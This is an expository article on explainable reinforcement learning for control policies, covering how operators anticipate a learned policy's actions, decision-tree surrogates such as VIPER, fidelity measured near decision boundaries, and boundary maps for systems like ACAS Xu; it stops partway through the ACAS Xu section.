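# Explaining learned control policies so that people can anticipate what they will do

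## What an operator needs to predict about a learned policy

A learned control policy is a program, usually a neural network, that picks an action based on measurements of its surroundings. In a car, the action might be to brake or change lanes, and in an air traffic tool, it might be to turn an aircraft or change its altitude. Engineers choose a goal, and the program learns its own rule for choosing actions by practising, mostly in simulation. The rule may work well but come with no description of what it will do in each situation. Explainable reinforcement learning is the research field that tries to supply that description. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) reviews more than 250 papers.

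People who work beside such a system need the description mainly for anticipation, which means correctly predicting whether and when the policy will change its action. Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) argue in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems* that this matters for safety because users who can predict a system's behaviour are aware of where it may fail. Otherwise they may notice a failure late, because a wrong action in a long sequence of decisions often gives no clear sign of trouble until its consequences appear.

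A learned policy may operate in traffic made up of cars, aircraft or data. *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lee, Bayen and colleagues, 2024) describes learned controllers that ran on 100 automated vehicles to smooth highway traffic. In a computer network, the traffic is packets, and the policy chooses which link to send them down.

### States, actions and rewards

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. At each time step, the policy π receives a state s, a list of numbers that describes the situation, and chooses an action a, written π(s) = a. The surroundings then move to a new state, partly because of the action and partly on their own, and a formula that the engineers wrote scores the step with a single number, the reward. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward over a whole run. Some policies give each action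 a probability, π(a|s), and draw one at random, so even someone who knew such a policy perfectly could predict only how likely each action is.

Project Bluebird, a partnership between the UK air navigation provider NATS, the Alan Turing Institute and the University of Exeter, has trained a policy of this kind for aircraft. According to its case study *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, the state contains the bearings, distances and vertical separations between aircraft, the time since the last action, and each aircraft's deviation from its planned route. The actions are turns, climbs and descents, which the policy would recommend to a human controller. The reward rises when aircraft stay near the centreline of their route and keep apart, and falls when commands are excessive or oscillate. So far the policy has run only in simulation. The case study also describes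 a supervised trial in live traffic, but this is a plausible scenario that has not taken place.

Carvell, De Ath and colleagues (2026) built the agent and, in *Online Action-Stacking Improves Reinforcement Learning Performance for Air Traffic Control*, count doing nothing as one of its actions. The agent may choose this action for long stretches, so an operator needs to predict when it will do something else.

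Knowing the reward does not tell an operator when that moment will come. The Bluebird case study notes that different weightings of the same aims produce qualitatively different behaviour, and an operator cannot read the distance at which a turn begins from any weighting. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (2025) also points out that training optimises the reward over a whole episode and does not directly optimise the next action. A single step can therefore look pointless and still be part of a good run.

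### Why the weights do not give the answer

A neural network computes its action by passing the state through layers of arithmetic defined by numbers called weights. The Bluebird policy has about 8,320 weights, which is very few by current standards. A computer can use them to calculate whether the policy will turn an aircraft in any given state, but a person reading through them won't find a threshold for turning.

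A single unit of a network could represent the rule "act when the gap d falls below 15 + 3v", where v is the speed at which the gap is closing. With weights of 1 on d and −3 on v and a constant of −15, its output is positive exactly when the gap exceeds 15 + 3v. Multiplying all three numbers by the same positive factor leaves this threshold unchanged, and the whole network behaves identically if the next layer's weight on the unit is divided by that factor. For example, the unit could use 0.2, −0.6 and −3 if the next layer weighted it five times as heavily. Training may also spread the rule over dozens of units that partly cancel one another. A single weight therefore means little by itself, because the action depends on the combination.

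AI models have begun to interpret weights that people cannot read, with mixed results. Takehi and colleagues at MIT reported in 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell from weights alone what small networks had learned to do. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated the work with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. From the weights of Atari-playing policies, about fourteen thousand numbers each, Claude named the right game in 14 of 20 attempts. In 47 of 56 runs on simpler control tasks, it named the benchmark that had the same number of inputs and outputs as the network, which anyone could guess without looking at the weights.

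Identifying the game a policy plays does not tell an operator when the policy will act differently. Crayton (2026), in *Reading, Writing and Repairing Game-Theoretic Policies in Weight Space*, came closer to predicting this, using networks of 1,218 weights that play a repeated two-choice game. A mid-size open model, working without tools, had to report a network's action after each of fifteen sequences of opponent moves. It got all fifteen right in 34 of 36 replies, and in a related task it recovered the network's complete program in 62 of 66. A model can therefore read a policy of this size from its weights. It was worse at locating faults. When Crayton changed one output of a well-playing network and asked for the round in which play first goes wrong, only 5 of 18 replies were correct. That task is harder in more than one way, since the model must also work out what correct play would be.

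These small networks also take yes-or-no inputs, so a short table can cover every case. A gap in metres can have any value, so one has to find the point on a continuous scale where the action changes. The evidence for larger networks is less encouraging. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 image classifiers of about 125,000 weights. Claude's arithmetic was sound at the first and last layers, but its guesses leaned on familiar datasets, and there was no sign that it traced inputs through to outputs. Most of those results come from single runs, and Ahmed did not directly test whether Claude could compute an output. Still, nobody has yet shown that a language model can reliably work out from a driving policy's weights when the policy will brake. Running the policy takes little compute, though, and many methods of explanation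 start by feeding it states and recording what it does.

### A driving policy small enough to check by hand

An invented policy makes the operator's problem easier to see. A car follows another on a motorway. Its policy receives three numbers: the gap ahead d in metres, the closing speed v in metres per second, and the gap L in the lane to the left, also in metres. It behaves like this:

- If d is at least 15 + 3v, it keeps its lane and speed.
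- If d is below that and L is at least 25, it changes to the left lane.
- If d is below that and L is less than 25, it brakes.

Imagine that training produced a network with exactly this behaviour, and that the person watching has never seen the three lines.

At d = 40 and v = 5, the threshold is 15 + 3 × 5 = 30 m. The gap is 10 m above it, so the car carries on. The gap shrinks by 5 m every second and, if nothing else changes, reaches the threshold in 2 seconds. In general, the time left is (d − 15 − 3v) / v, as long as v is positive and constant. If the car ahead slows down so that v = 9 while the gap is still 40 m, the threshold rises to 42 m and the action changes at once.

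An operator might want to know three things in this scene. One is what the policy will do now. It will keep its lane and speed, and a person who has watched it for a minute could probably predict that.

An operator also needs to predict what the policy would do if one nearby vehicle changed speed or position. For the car ahead, this requires knowing that the threshold depends on closing speed. At a gap of 40 m, the action changes at v = 25/3, or about 8.3 m/s, so the car ahead has to slow by only a little over 3 m/s. A vehicle in the left lane can have a delayed effect. If it cuts L from 60 m to 10 m, the policy's present action stays the same, so the change isn't visible until two seconds later, when the car brakes instead of changing lane.

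The operator also needs to predict how soon the policy will switch, which requires a forecast of the traffic as well as knowledge of the policy. The answer of 2 seconds assumes a constant closing speed. If the car ahead brakes gently, at 1 m/s², the gap shrinks faster and the threshold rises, so the policy switches after about 1.2 seconds. If the car brakes at 2 m/s², the policy switches after about 0.8 seconds.

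An operator can get some of these right and be badly wrong about the rest. Suppose an operator believes that the car reacts when the gap falls below 30 m. At v = 5 that belief gives the correct action and time. At v = 9 it is off by 12 m, so the operator expects the car to carry on when it is already braking or moving left. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* reports that researchers running prediction tests have mostly asked people to predict a policy's next action, then scored their answers against what the policy does. A good score on such a test does not necessarily mean that people know how soon the action will change.

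### Seconds for operators, hours for engineers

An operator supervises the system or works beside it while it runs, as an air traffic controller does. An engineer builds, debugs, certifies or maintains it. The engineer can take an afternoon to study one odd turn, reloading the state, changing a single number and running the policy again, while the operator in the driving example has at most 2 seconds.

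The Bluebird case study treats controllers and developers as having different needs, which may call for entirely different methods. A controller wants to know, in operational language, why this aircraft should turn, why now and why by this much. A developer wants to see which part of the reward shaped the behaviour and where the policy was uncertain. The case study also warns that reading an explanation takes attention away from the traffic. Controllers decide within seconds, so an explanation that a developer would welcome could slow a controller down.

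The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) makes a similar distinction in the second issue of its *Concept Paper* on machine learning (2024), separating the explanations that engineers, certifiers and accident investigators need from those that pilots and controllers need in operation. A proposed third issue, which EASA (2026) opened for comment until August 12, extends the guidance to reinforcement learning.

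In the second issue, EASA wants information to reach the user before any action that will affect the conduct of the operation, partly to avoid startling them and partly to leave them time to react. In a time-critical situation, however, it sees no need for or benefit from a real-time explanation. In the driving example, a message that appears as the car starts to brake comes too late to help the driver anticipate the braking, and one that appears a second earlier has to be very short. The operator must therefore learn much of what they need to know about the policy before the drive begins. EASA uses the term "latent explainability" for knowledge from training that users draw on later to work out for themselves why the system acts as it does.

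### A whole policy or one decision, the original or a copy

Explanations also differ in what they explain, and Saulières sorts them into explanations of the whole policy, of a particular sequence of actions, and of a single action in a given situation. Many authors call whole-policy explanations global and single-action explanations local. For the driving policy, the three lines above are a global explanation. A local explanation might be "The car braked because the gap was 29 m, under the 30 m limit, and there was no room on the left."

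That sentence can be entirely true and might still lead an operator to believe in a fixed limit of 30 m, because it describes one moment at one closing speed and leaves out how the limit changes. EASA expects whole-model explanations to serve mainly the people involved in development and investigation, and suggests that explanations of single outputs suit end users because they can be simpler. That seems right for judging a recommendation already on the screen but doubtful for anticipating the next one, since the operator then needs at least a rough understanding, learned in advance, of how the policy behaves across situations that have not happened yet. A single-decision explanation can help if it mentions what would have changed the outcome, or if the operator sees enough of them to work out the pattern.

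Engineers can explain a whole policy in two ways. They can train a policy that is readable from the start, such as a set of rules or a decision tree (a branching series of yes-or-no questions), or they can train an unreadable network and then fit a surrogate, a simpler model that copies its actions. Saulières counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that build a surrogate, with decision trees making up half of the surrogates. A surrogate can look identical to a readable policy on the page, but it only describes the network that controls the system, and the description may be wrong. Tambwekar and Gombolay call this a critical flaw of trees made by copying, and in their own study they used a tree that was itself the policy driving a car.

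In the driving example, fitting a surrogate mostly to traffic that closes at around 5 m/s might produce the rule "keep lane and speed if the gap is at least 30 m". The surrogate would agree with the network in almost every state used to fit it. But if the car ahead slowed, so that d = 40 m and v = 9 m/s, the surrogate would predict no change when the network had already changed its action.

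## Extracting rules and checking them where the action changes

As the fixed 30 m limit showed, a surrogate's quality is limited by the states engineers fit it to. Much of the work in copying a policy into a decision tree is therefore collecting states. Fitting the tree is easy once engineers have a long list of states, each labeled with the policy's action.

### Copying a policy into a tree

For the driving policy, the copying would go like this:

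1. The engineer lets the network drive in simulation and records the states it visits.
2. The engineer labels each state with the action that the network chooses there. This needs no human judgement, since the network can answer for any state.
3. A fitting program tries every variable and every cut-off, and keeps the question that best separates the actions, perhaps "is the gap below 27 m?". It repeats the search within each of the two groups until the tree reaches a size limit.
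4. The engineer lets the tree drive. Its mistakes carry the car into states that the network seldom visits, such as a gap of 8 m at a high closing speed.
5. The network labels these new states, the engineer adds them to the list, and the program fits a fresh tree to the whole list.
6. The engineer repeats steps 4 and 5 for a set number of rounds and keeps the best tree.

Without steps 4 and 5, the tree would have no examples of what the network does after the kinds of mistakes the tree makes. This loop is DAgger (dataset aggregation), a 2011 imitation learning algorithm.

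Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, added weights to the loop and called the result VIPER. Many later papers on copied trees still compare themselves with it. VIPER uses two estimates of future return: V(s), the return from following the network's policy from state s onwards, and Q(s, a), the return from taking action a first and following the policy after that. Each state gets the weight

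V(s) − min Q(s, a),

where the minimum is over all actions. This is the cost of the worst possible action in that state. States with high weights turn up more often in the data for the next tree. At a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 8 m/s, keeping speed means a crash, so the weight is large. On an empty road no action does much harm, and the weight is small.

Bastani and colleagues justify the weights with an imaginary corridor. A side door near the left end leads to the full prize, and the right end holds a slightly smaller one. The original policy walks left and takes the door. A copy that always walks left differs from it at only one step, but misses the door and earns nothing. Counting agreements would favour this copy over one that always walks right, which disagrees with the original at almost every step but earns nearly the full prize. The weights also made trees smaller. In the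 Atari game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes (questions and end points together) matched the network's perfect score, while the unweighted loop needed 7,967 nodes to do so.

However, these weights can be counterproductive when the goal is to anticipate the policy's actions. If a policy picks the action with the highest Q, two actions have nearly the same value at a decision boundary, so a small change can switch the choice. When there are only two actions, V(s) − min Q(s, a) is close to zero there, and VIPER gives the least weight to the states where the action changes. A third, disastrous action can keep the weight high, so the effect varies from task to task. *Low-Complexity Policy Tessellations in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) found a related pattern in inventory and queueing problems. Methods that estimate the boundary directly made most of their errors in states where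 the best actions were nearly equal in value, and where an error should reduce the return only slightly. That is reassuring for someone who wants to run the tree, but less so for an operator, who can be just as surprised by a change of action that made little difference to the return.

Recent papers also copy policies into decision trees, with and without the loop. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, build a tree with DAgger, take the branch that applies to the current state and have a language model turn it into a sentence. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, fit one tree per drone to 100,000 recorded decisions, so that a program can calculate how often the drones would collide. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree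 pruning* (2026) starts with copies of up to 1,024 leaves (end points that each hold an action) and prunes them. The copies earned about as much reward as the networks in most of its test tasks, but much less on HalfCheetah and Walker2D, two simulated walking robots.

### Training the tree itself

Engineers can avoid copying by training a tree as the policy, as Tambwekar and Gombolay did for the car in their study. But the usual training methods don't work on a tree's yes-or-no questions, because they rely on small adjustments that improve the return. Moving a cut-off from 30 m to 30.1 m changes nothing in most states and flips the action in a few.

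Differentiable decision trees avoid this problem by softening the tests during training. Suppose a tree tests whether the gap d is below 30 m, and the car brakes at 4 m/s² if it is and does not brake otherwise. The softened tree gives the braking leaf a weight of 1 / (1 + e^((d − 30)/2)), with d in metres, and takes the weighted average of the two leaves. At 28 m the weight is 0.73 and the car brakes at 2.9 m/s². At 32 m the weight is 0.27 and the car brakes at 1.1 m/s². The output now changes smoothly with the cut-off, so training can adjust the cut-off. In a continuous control tree, whose output is a quantity such as acceleration, each leaf can hold a short formula instead of a fixed value. Saulières lists ten works that train trees directly, including Silva and colleagues (2019) and Paleja and colleagues (2022).

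A softened tree is hard to read because every leaf contributes to every action. If engineers harden the questions only after training, the car that braked at 2.9 m/s² at a gap of 28 m will brake at 4 m/s², and at 32 m it won't brake at all. The hardened tree only approximates the one that was trained, and it can perform much worse. *DiPRL* (2026) reports that on DoorKey, a grid puzzle in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door, an earlier method's program scored 0.63 when softened and 0.32 after hardening. *DiPRL* therefore hardens its programs gradually during training.

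In the *DiPRL* experiments, VIPER's trees scored lower than the networks they copied on the same puzzle (0.55 against 0.97) and on a simulated lunar landing (164 against 283). VIPER matched the network on the much easier task of balancing a pole on a cart. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) reports that VIPER's trees are also larger than they need to be for the return they achieve.

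Language models offer another way to put a readable rule inside the policy. In *Rule-Bottleneck Reinforcement Learning* (Tec, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes several rules at each step, a trained network selects one, and the language model derives the action from it. For example, one rule for a system that issues heat alerts is to warn when the heat index exceeds 105°F if at least three warnings remain in the budget. But the model writes new rules at every step, so someone who has read the current rule still has to guess the next one.

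### Programs, and answers to "when do you do that?"

A tree's questions usually compare one measurement with one number, but a program can also refer to objects and the relations between them. *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) copies networks into ordered lists of rules in the programming language Prolog, where the first rule that applies determines the action. In the key-and-door puzzle, a rule can be "move in direction D if D leads towards the key".

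A decision tree that splits on grid coordinates has to learn each layout cell by cell. Garrido-Merchán copied a policy from an 8 × 8 grid into nine rules and ran them on 6 × 6 and 16 × 16 grids, where their returns were 0.947 and 0.988. Trees over coordinates had a return of zero on both. However, the list of rules is short largely because of terms like "leads towards the key", which stands for a path-finding routine that a person wrote in advance. On the pole-balancing task, where the measurements are plain numbers with no relations to exploit, the rules had lower returns than VIPER's trees.

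Garrido-Merchán's method then edits the rules and keeps any edit that raises the return. In a small version of the puzzle, the edited program reached the best possible return in every run. But each edit may also make the program behave less like the network. The edits are an improvement if the program will replace the network, but if the network stays in control, the edited program describes a policy that nobody is using.

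An operator may want to ask about one action instead of reading the whole program. Hayes and Shah (2017) had robots answer questions such as "When do you do X?". Their method collects the states in which the policy does X and describes them with a fixed list of yes-or-no statements. It then finds a short logical formula that is true in those states and no others, and puts the formula into a sentence template. For the driving policy, the answer to "When do you brake?" might be "when the car ahead is near and the left lane is not free". *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extended such queries to teams of search-and-rescue robots. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), Boggess, Kraus and Feng extended them to teams in which each member acts on its own. In *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents*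 (2025), users describe a pattern of behaviour on a simulated highway and watch recorded clips that fit it, rather than getting an answer in words.

A "when" answer is more direct than a tree for someone waiting for one particular action, but it depends just as much on its vocabulary. If that vocabulary defines "near" as a gap below 30 m, the answer reintroduces the fixed limit, and the error is harder to spot because the number no longer appears in the sentence.

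### Measuring agreement near the boundary

The usual score for a copy is its fidelity, the share of states in which it chooses the same action as the policy. For a tree T, a policy π and n test states s₁, …, sₙ,

fidelity = (number of states sᵢ with T(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)) / n.

The score depends on which states an engineer tests. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* (2020) distinguishes the states that the original policy visits from those that the copy would visit if it were in control. If the copy is a tree that will replace the network, the second set matters, because the tree will have to act in the states that its own mistakes lead to. An operator watching the network needs the tree to match it in the states that the network reaches, including rare ones that follow when another driver does something odd.

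Fidelity can be misleadingly high even when it is measured on the right states, because most of them are easy to predict. If the Bluebird air traffic agent did nothing in 95% of states, a tree that always predicted "nothing" would have 95% fidelity but would never predict an instruction.

Near-boundary fidelity leaves the easy states out. If B is the decision boundary and dist(s, B) is the distance from state s to the nearest point on it, then

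near-boundary fidelity = Pr[T(s) = π(s), given that dist(s, B) ≤ τ],

where the engineer chooses the distance τ. Lee, Seong and colleagues (2026), in *On the Decompositionality of Neural Networks*, define the matching rate of disagreement for image and language classifiers that they split into parts. The formula carries over to control, because a policy with a fixed list of actions also sorts its inputs into classes.

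The driving policy shows how far the two scores can differ. Take closing speeds from 0 to 8 m/s and ask only whether the car carries on or acts, leaving aside whether it brakes or changes lane. The policy acts when the gap falls below 15 + 3v. Suppose the tree has learned this instead:

- If v is below 4, act when the gap is below 21 m.
- Otherwise, act when the gap is below 33 m.

The tree and the policy disagree in the strip between the two limits. At v = 0 the strip is 6 m wide (15 m against 21 m). It shrinks to nothing at v = 2, widens to 6 m at v = 4, and repeats this pattern between 4 and 8. Its average width is 3 m. If gaps are spread evenly from 0 to 100 m and speeds evenly from 0 to 8 m/s, the tree disagrees with the policy in 3% of states, so its fidelity is 97%.

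Near-boundary fidelity counts only the states in which the gap is within 6 m of the policy's limit. This band is 12 m wide at every speed and contains all the states where the tree and the policy disagree. The tree is wrong in 3/12 of the band, or 25%, so its near-boundary fidelity is 75%. Testing gaps of up to 200 m would raise overall fidelity to 98.5% but leave near-boundary fidelity at 75%.

The tree's error makes the operator expect the change too early or too late. At 5 m/s, the policy acts at 30 m, but the tree predicts 33 m. The gap closes by 5 m each second, so the tree predicts the change 0.6 seconds too early. At 4 m/s, the tree is off by 6 m and predicts the change 1.5 seconds too early. Just below 4 m/s, it predicts the change about 1.5 seconds too late, because the tree has switched to its other limit while the policy has barely changed.

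We know the formula for the boundary in this example, but with a real network, engineers have to find the boundary. Lee and colleagues start with two inputs that get different answers and keep halving the distance between them. At v = 5, suppose the network acts at a gap of 20 m and carries on at 44 m. At the midpoint, 32 m, it carries on, so the boundary lies between 20 and 32 m. At 26 m it acts, so the boundary lies between 26 and 32 m. Ten halvings in total narrow the range to about 2 cm.

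They also use a test that needs less computation, which counts a state as near the boundary if the network's two highest action scores are close. Those scores aren't in metres, so states with equally close scores may lie at different distances from the boundary. Distance also has to be defined carefully when a state includes both metres and metres per second. The example avoids this problem by measuring distance along the gap alone.

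*A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) shows that, for problems with suitable structure, the error in the location of the boundary between actions controls how much a reconstructed policy disagrees with the original. In its experiments, sampling near the boundary took fewer samples than sampling evenly to reach the same accuracy.

### What a deeper tree buys

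More questions make the driving tree more accurate. The table below divides the speeds from 0 to 8 m/s into equal bands and uses the best fixed limit for each band. The last column gives the largest timing error at constant closing speeds between 4 and 8 m/s.

| Speed bands | Questions per decision | Leaves | Wrong, all states | Wrong, within 6 m | Largest timing error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
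| 1 | 1 | 2 | 6% | 37.5% | 1.5 s |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3% | 25% | 1.5 s |
| 4 | 3 | 8 | 1.5% | 12.5% | 0.75 s |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 0.75% | 6.3% | 0.4 s |
| 16 | 5 | 32 | 0.4% | 3.1% | 0.2 s |

Each doubling of the tree halves the overall error. But going from one band to two leaves the largest timing error the same size and only moves it from v = 8 to v = 4. An engineer who looked only at fidelity would see it rise from 94% to 97% and might assume that the timing of the predictions had improved throughout.

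A person can learn four leaves and perhaps eight, but thirty-two is a lot to remember for one sloping line. The number grows quickly with more variables. If the limit depended on four measurements besides the gap, dividing each into eight bands would give 8⁴ = 4,096 combinations, each with its own limit. Garrido-Merchán proves more generally that with B bands per measurement, the smallest achievable disagreement shrinks in proportion to 1/B, but the number of rules needed to copy a slanted boundary in d dimensions can grow as B^(d−1).

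A tree that closely matches a policy can be too large for a person to follow. Farooq and Iqbal extracted trees from networks that control drones searching a 20 × 20 grid for targets. With up to 10 questions per decision, the trees agreed with the networks in 91.2% of test states. With up to 15, agreement rose to 97.9%, but each tree contained about 1,800 questions. Allowing 20 more than doubled the size of the tree and raised agreement by only 0.4 percentage points. For auditing, Farooq and Iqbal suggest pulling out subtrees of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to likely collisions. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that a person can't work through a deep VIPER tree unaided, even though a computer can always trace the branch behind an action.

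A smaller tree may match the original policy much less often. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained a tree with 100 leaves to copy a neural network that reroutes electricity. The tree picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. Agreement rose to 99.9% when they accepted a match anywhere among the top three actions, but an operator who has to know which switch will move next needs the stricter figure. A larger model, a forest of 100 trees with about 190,000 nodes in total, did worse. It matched the preferred action in only 63.3% of states, possibly because Dmitruka and Freivalds had drawn the training labels at random from the network's action probabilities.

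### Questions a person can answer

A decision tree can need fewer questions if it is given a better input. The condition d < 15 + 3v is the same as d − 3v < 15, and d − 3v is the gap that will remain in three seconds if the closing speed stays the same. A tree with this quantity as an input needs only one question: "Will the gap be below 15 m three seconds from now?" This question matches the condition exactly at every speed, and an operator can picture it.

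Farooq and Iqbal measured how much such inputs help. Trees that used only the drones' raw observations agreed with the networks in 78.2% of states. When they added quantities such as the distance to the nearest target, information about the messages between drones, and task progress, agreement rose to 97.9% at the same tree depth. However, someone has to think of these quantities, and a poor choice can leave the tree both large and inaccurate.

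When a policy works from images, engineers may let another neural network choose the tree's inputs. In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) fit trees to 16 numbers that a network extracts from the screen of an Atari game. One tree first tests whether feature F13 is at most 0.81. Anyone given the numbers can follow the tree to an action, but a person watching the screen can't see F13 approaching 0.81, so the tree doesn't help them anticipate when the action will change. The drone trees are far larger, but an observer would learn more from any one of their tests of distance.

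### Equal agreement, different behaviour

Fidelity measures agreement one state at a time. In use, each action affects the next state, so copies with similar fidelity can behave very differently. Qian and colleagues report that, on the lunar landing task, a tree agreed with one network in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of the network's return, while a simpler formula-based copy agreed in 73% and earned 198.4%. Neither copy behaves like the network, and an operator who learned from the one with the higher return would expect better landings than the network achieves.

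Rare disagreements can also accumulate over a long run. The drone trees disagree with their networks in 2.1% of states, and a run lasts up to 200 steps. If disagreements were independent across steps, about 98.6% of full-length runs would contain at least one. Most disagreements evidently do little harm, because the trees collide in 0.3% of runs and the networks in 0.2%. The difference is larger for finding every target, which the trees do in 43.8% of runs and the networks in 48.2%.

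Farooq and Iqbal attribute the difference to where the disagreements occur. 68% occur where a drone has at least three neighbours in communication range, and only 7% where another drone is within two cells. These figures are shares of the disagreements, but an operator needs the error rate within each kind of state. If states close to another drone made up 1% of all states, the tree would be wrong in about 15% of them. If they made up 20%, it would be wrong in less than 1%.

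To check whether a copy of a policy behaves like the original, one has to run both from the same starting points and compare when each changes its action. Testing them on a longer list of states would not be enough. For an operator, the timing of these changes matters more than the total return, because two policies can get the same return and still change actions seconds apart.

### Rudin's objection, and how far measurement answers it

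Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that copies of this kind are inherently misleading. If a copy matched the original everywhere, the original would be unnecessary. Any other copy is wrong somewhere, and its reader usually can't tell where. For high-stakes decisions, Rudin advises using a readable model from the start.

Bastani and colleagues encountered this problem when they copied a network that plays a simplified Pong into a tree with 31 nodes. Both played perfectly in tests, but when the researchers searched for failures, they found that if the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the tree's paddle can swing back and forth and miss, while the network's does not. An engineer who read the tree as a description of the network would have wrongly reported this fault in the network. Bastani and colleagues meant the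 tree itself to play the game, so for them the fault was in the product, and they repaired it by adding a question at the top of the tree.

A copy's error can be measured. With 20,000 independent test states, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard statistical bound, puts the true rate of disagreement within about one percentage point of the measured rate, with 95% confidence. *Extracting PAC Decision Trees from Black Box Binary Classifiers* (2024) calculates how many examples are enough to guarantee that a tree's disagreement stays below a chosen limit. The margin is wider near the boundary because fewer test states fall there. If 12% of the 20,000 lie in the band, as they would in the driving example, the margin grows to about 2.8 points. Lee and colleagues use the size of the whole sample in their version of the bound, which makes the near-boundary estimate look more certain than it is. Successive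 states in one run also resemble each other, so 20,000 of them carry less information than 20,000 independent states.

The consequences of disagreement are harder to bound. Farooq and Iqbal prove that the networks' probability of a collision is at most the trees' probability plus the number of steps times the rate of disagreement. With 200 steps and a disagreement rate of 2.1%, the added term is 4.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound is uninformative, so they relied on simulating the networks instead.

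Garrido-Merchán bounds the return lost by following the copy instead of the network. For every state in which the two differ, the method multiplies how often the network visits that state by how much return depends on the choice, then adds up the results. In the small version of the key-and-door puzzle, this bound was typically about 13,700 times tighter than a worst-case bound that treats every disagreement as disastrous. The calculation covered all 16,944 states that the agent could reach. Traffic states can't all be listed because gaps and speeds vary continuously, so engineers would have to estimate the sum from samples. The sum also wouldn't bound how early or late an operator's prediction might be.

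A bound on the position of the boundary is more useful for that. If an engineer can establish that the tree's limit is never more than 6 m from the policy's, then at a constant closing speed v the timing error is at most 6/v seconds, or 0.75 seconds at 8 m/s. The tree can also state its own uncertainty. At closing speeds from 4 to 8 m/s, the driving policy's limit lies between 27 and 39 m, and below 4 m/s it lies between 15 and 27 m. A more careful tree would therefore read:

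- If v is below 4, the car acts below 15 m and carries on from 27 m up. In between, it could do either.
- Otherwise, the car acts below 27 m and carries on from 39 m up. In between, it could do either.

This tree gives no prediction in 12% of states and is right in all the others. Its reader can tell where it might fail, which answers much of Rudin's objection. But it stops giving predictions as the change in action approaches. At v = 5, the gap takes 2.4 seconds to shrink from 39 to 27 m, and the operator knows only that the car will act at some point in that time.

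## Drawing maps of where the action changes

A boundary map can show the driving policy's sloping limit as a slope, whereas a decision tree has to break it into steps. The map colours each state by the action the policy chooses there, so the decision boundary appears where two colours meet. Aviation engineers call such a map a policy slice because it is a flat cut through a space with more than two dimensions.

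### From a grid of queries to a map

An engineer can draw a boundary map of any policy that a computer can run:

1. Choose two variables for the axes.
2. Fix every other variable at a stated value.
3. Run the policy at every point of a grid over the two axes.
4. Colour each point by the action.
5. Wherever neighbouring points differ in colour, run the policy at points between them until the position of the change is precise enough.

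For the driving policy, the axes can be the gap d, from 0 to 60 m in steps of 2 m, and the closing speed v, from 0 to 8 m/s in steps of 0.5 m/s. This grid takes 31 × 17 = 527 queries and locates the boundary to within 2 m at each speed. Halving that 2 m interval six times at each of the 17 speeds takes another 102 queries and locates the boundary to within about 3 cm. An even grid with the same precision in d would need more than 32,000 queries.

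The last step only sharpens boundaries that the first grid has found. If the policy also braked in a small patch between grid points, all the points around the patch would have the same colour, and the program would never test states inside it. As a check, an engineer can run the policy at a few thousand random states and compare its actions with the colours on the map.

Here is a coarse map of the driving policy with the gap in the left lane fixed at L = 30 m:

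| Closing speed | d = 10 m | d = 20 m | d = 30 m | d = 40 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 m/s | change left | change left | change left | keep |
| 6 m/s | change left | change left | change left | keep |
| 4 m/s | change left | change left | keep | keep |
| 2 m/s | change left | change left | keep | keep |
| 0 m/s | change left | keep | keep | keep |

When the car in the left lane is 10 m closer, at L = 20 m, every "change left" on the map becomes "brake". The axes and the boundary d = 15 + 3v stay the same, so an operator who had learned only the first map would correctly predict when the policy acts but would expect a lane change instead of braking.

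The engineer could instead fix v at 5 m/s and plot d against L. That map shows both limits, at d = 30 m and L = 25 m, but not how the limit on d changes with closing speed. For this policy, two maps of d against v are enough, because all that matters about L is whether it reaches 25 m. An engineer who didn't know the rule would have to redraw the map of d against v at many values of L to find that out.

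### Seven variables around one aircraft

Engineers have drawn maps like these for ACAS Xu, the unmanned-aircraft version of a family of airborne collision avoidance systems. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes the part of ACAS Xu that issues horizontal advisories. There are five possible advisories: clear of conflict, a weak left or right turn at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong left or right turn at 3 degrees per second.

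Seven variables determine the choice. The table below lists them with the number of values each can take in the version described in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026).

| Variable | Values | On a map of intruder position |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the intruder | 41 | shown |
| Bearing of the intruder from the own aircraft's heading | 39 | shown |
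| Intruder's heading relative to the own aircraft's | 39 | fixed |
| Own speed | 12 | fixed |
| Intruder's speed | 12 | fixed |
| Time until the aircraft lose vertical separation | 10 | fixed |
| Previous advisory | 5 | fixed |

Distance and bearing together give the intruder's position, which the map's two axes represent. The own aircraft is at the centre, with its direction of flight marked. The colour at each point shows the advisory the system would issue if the intruder were there.

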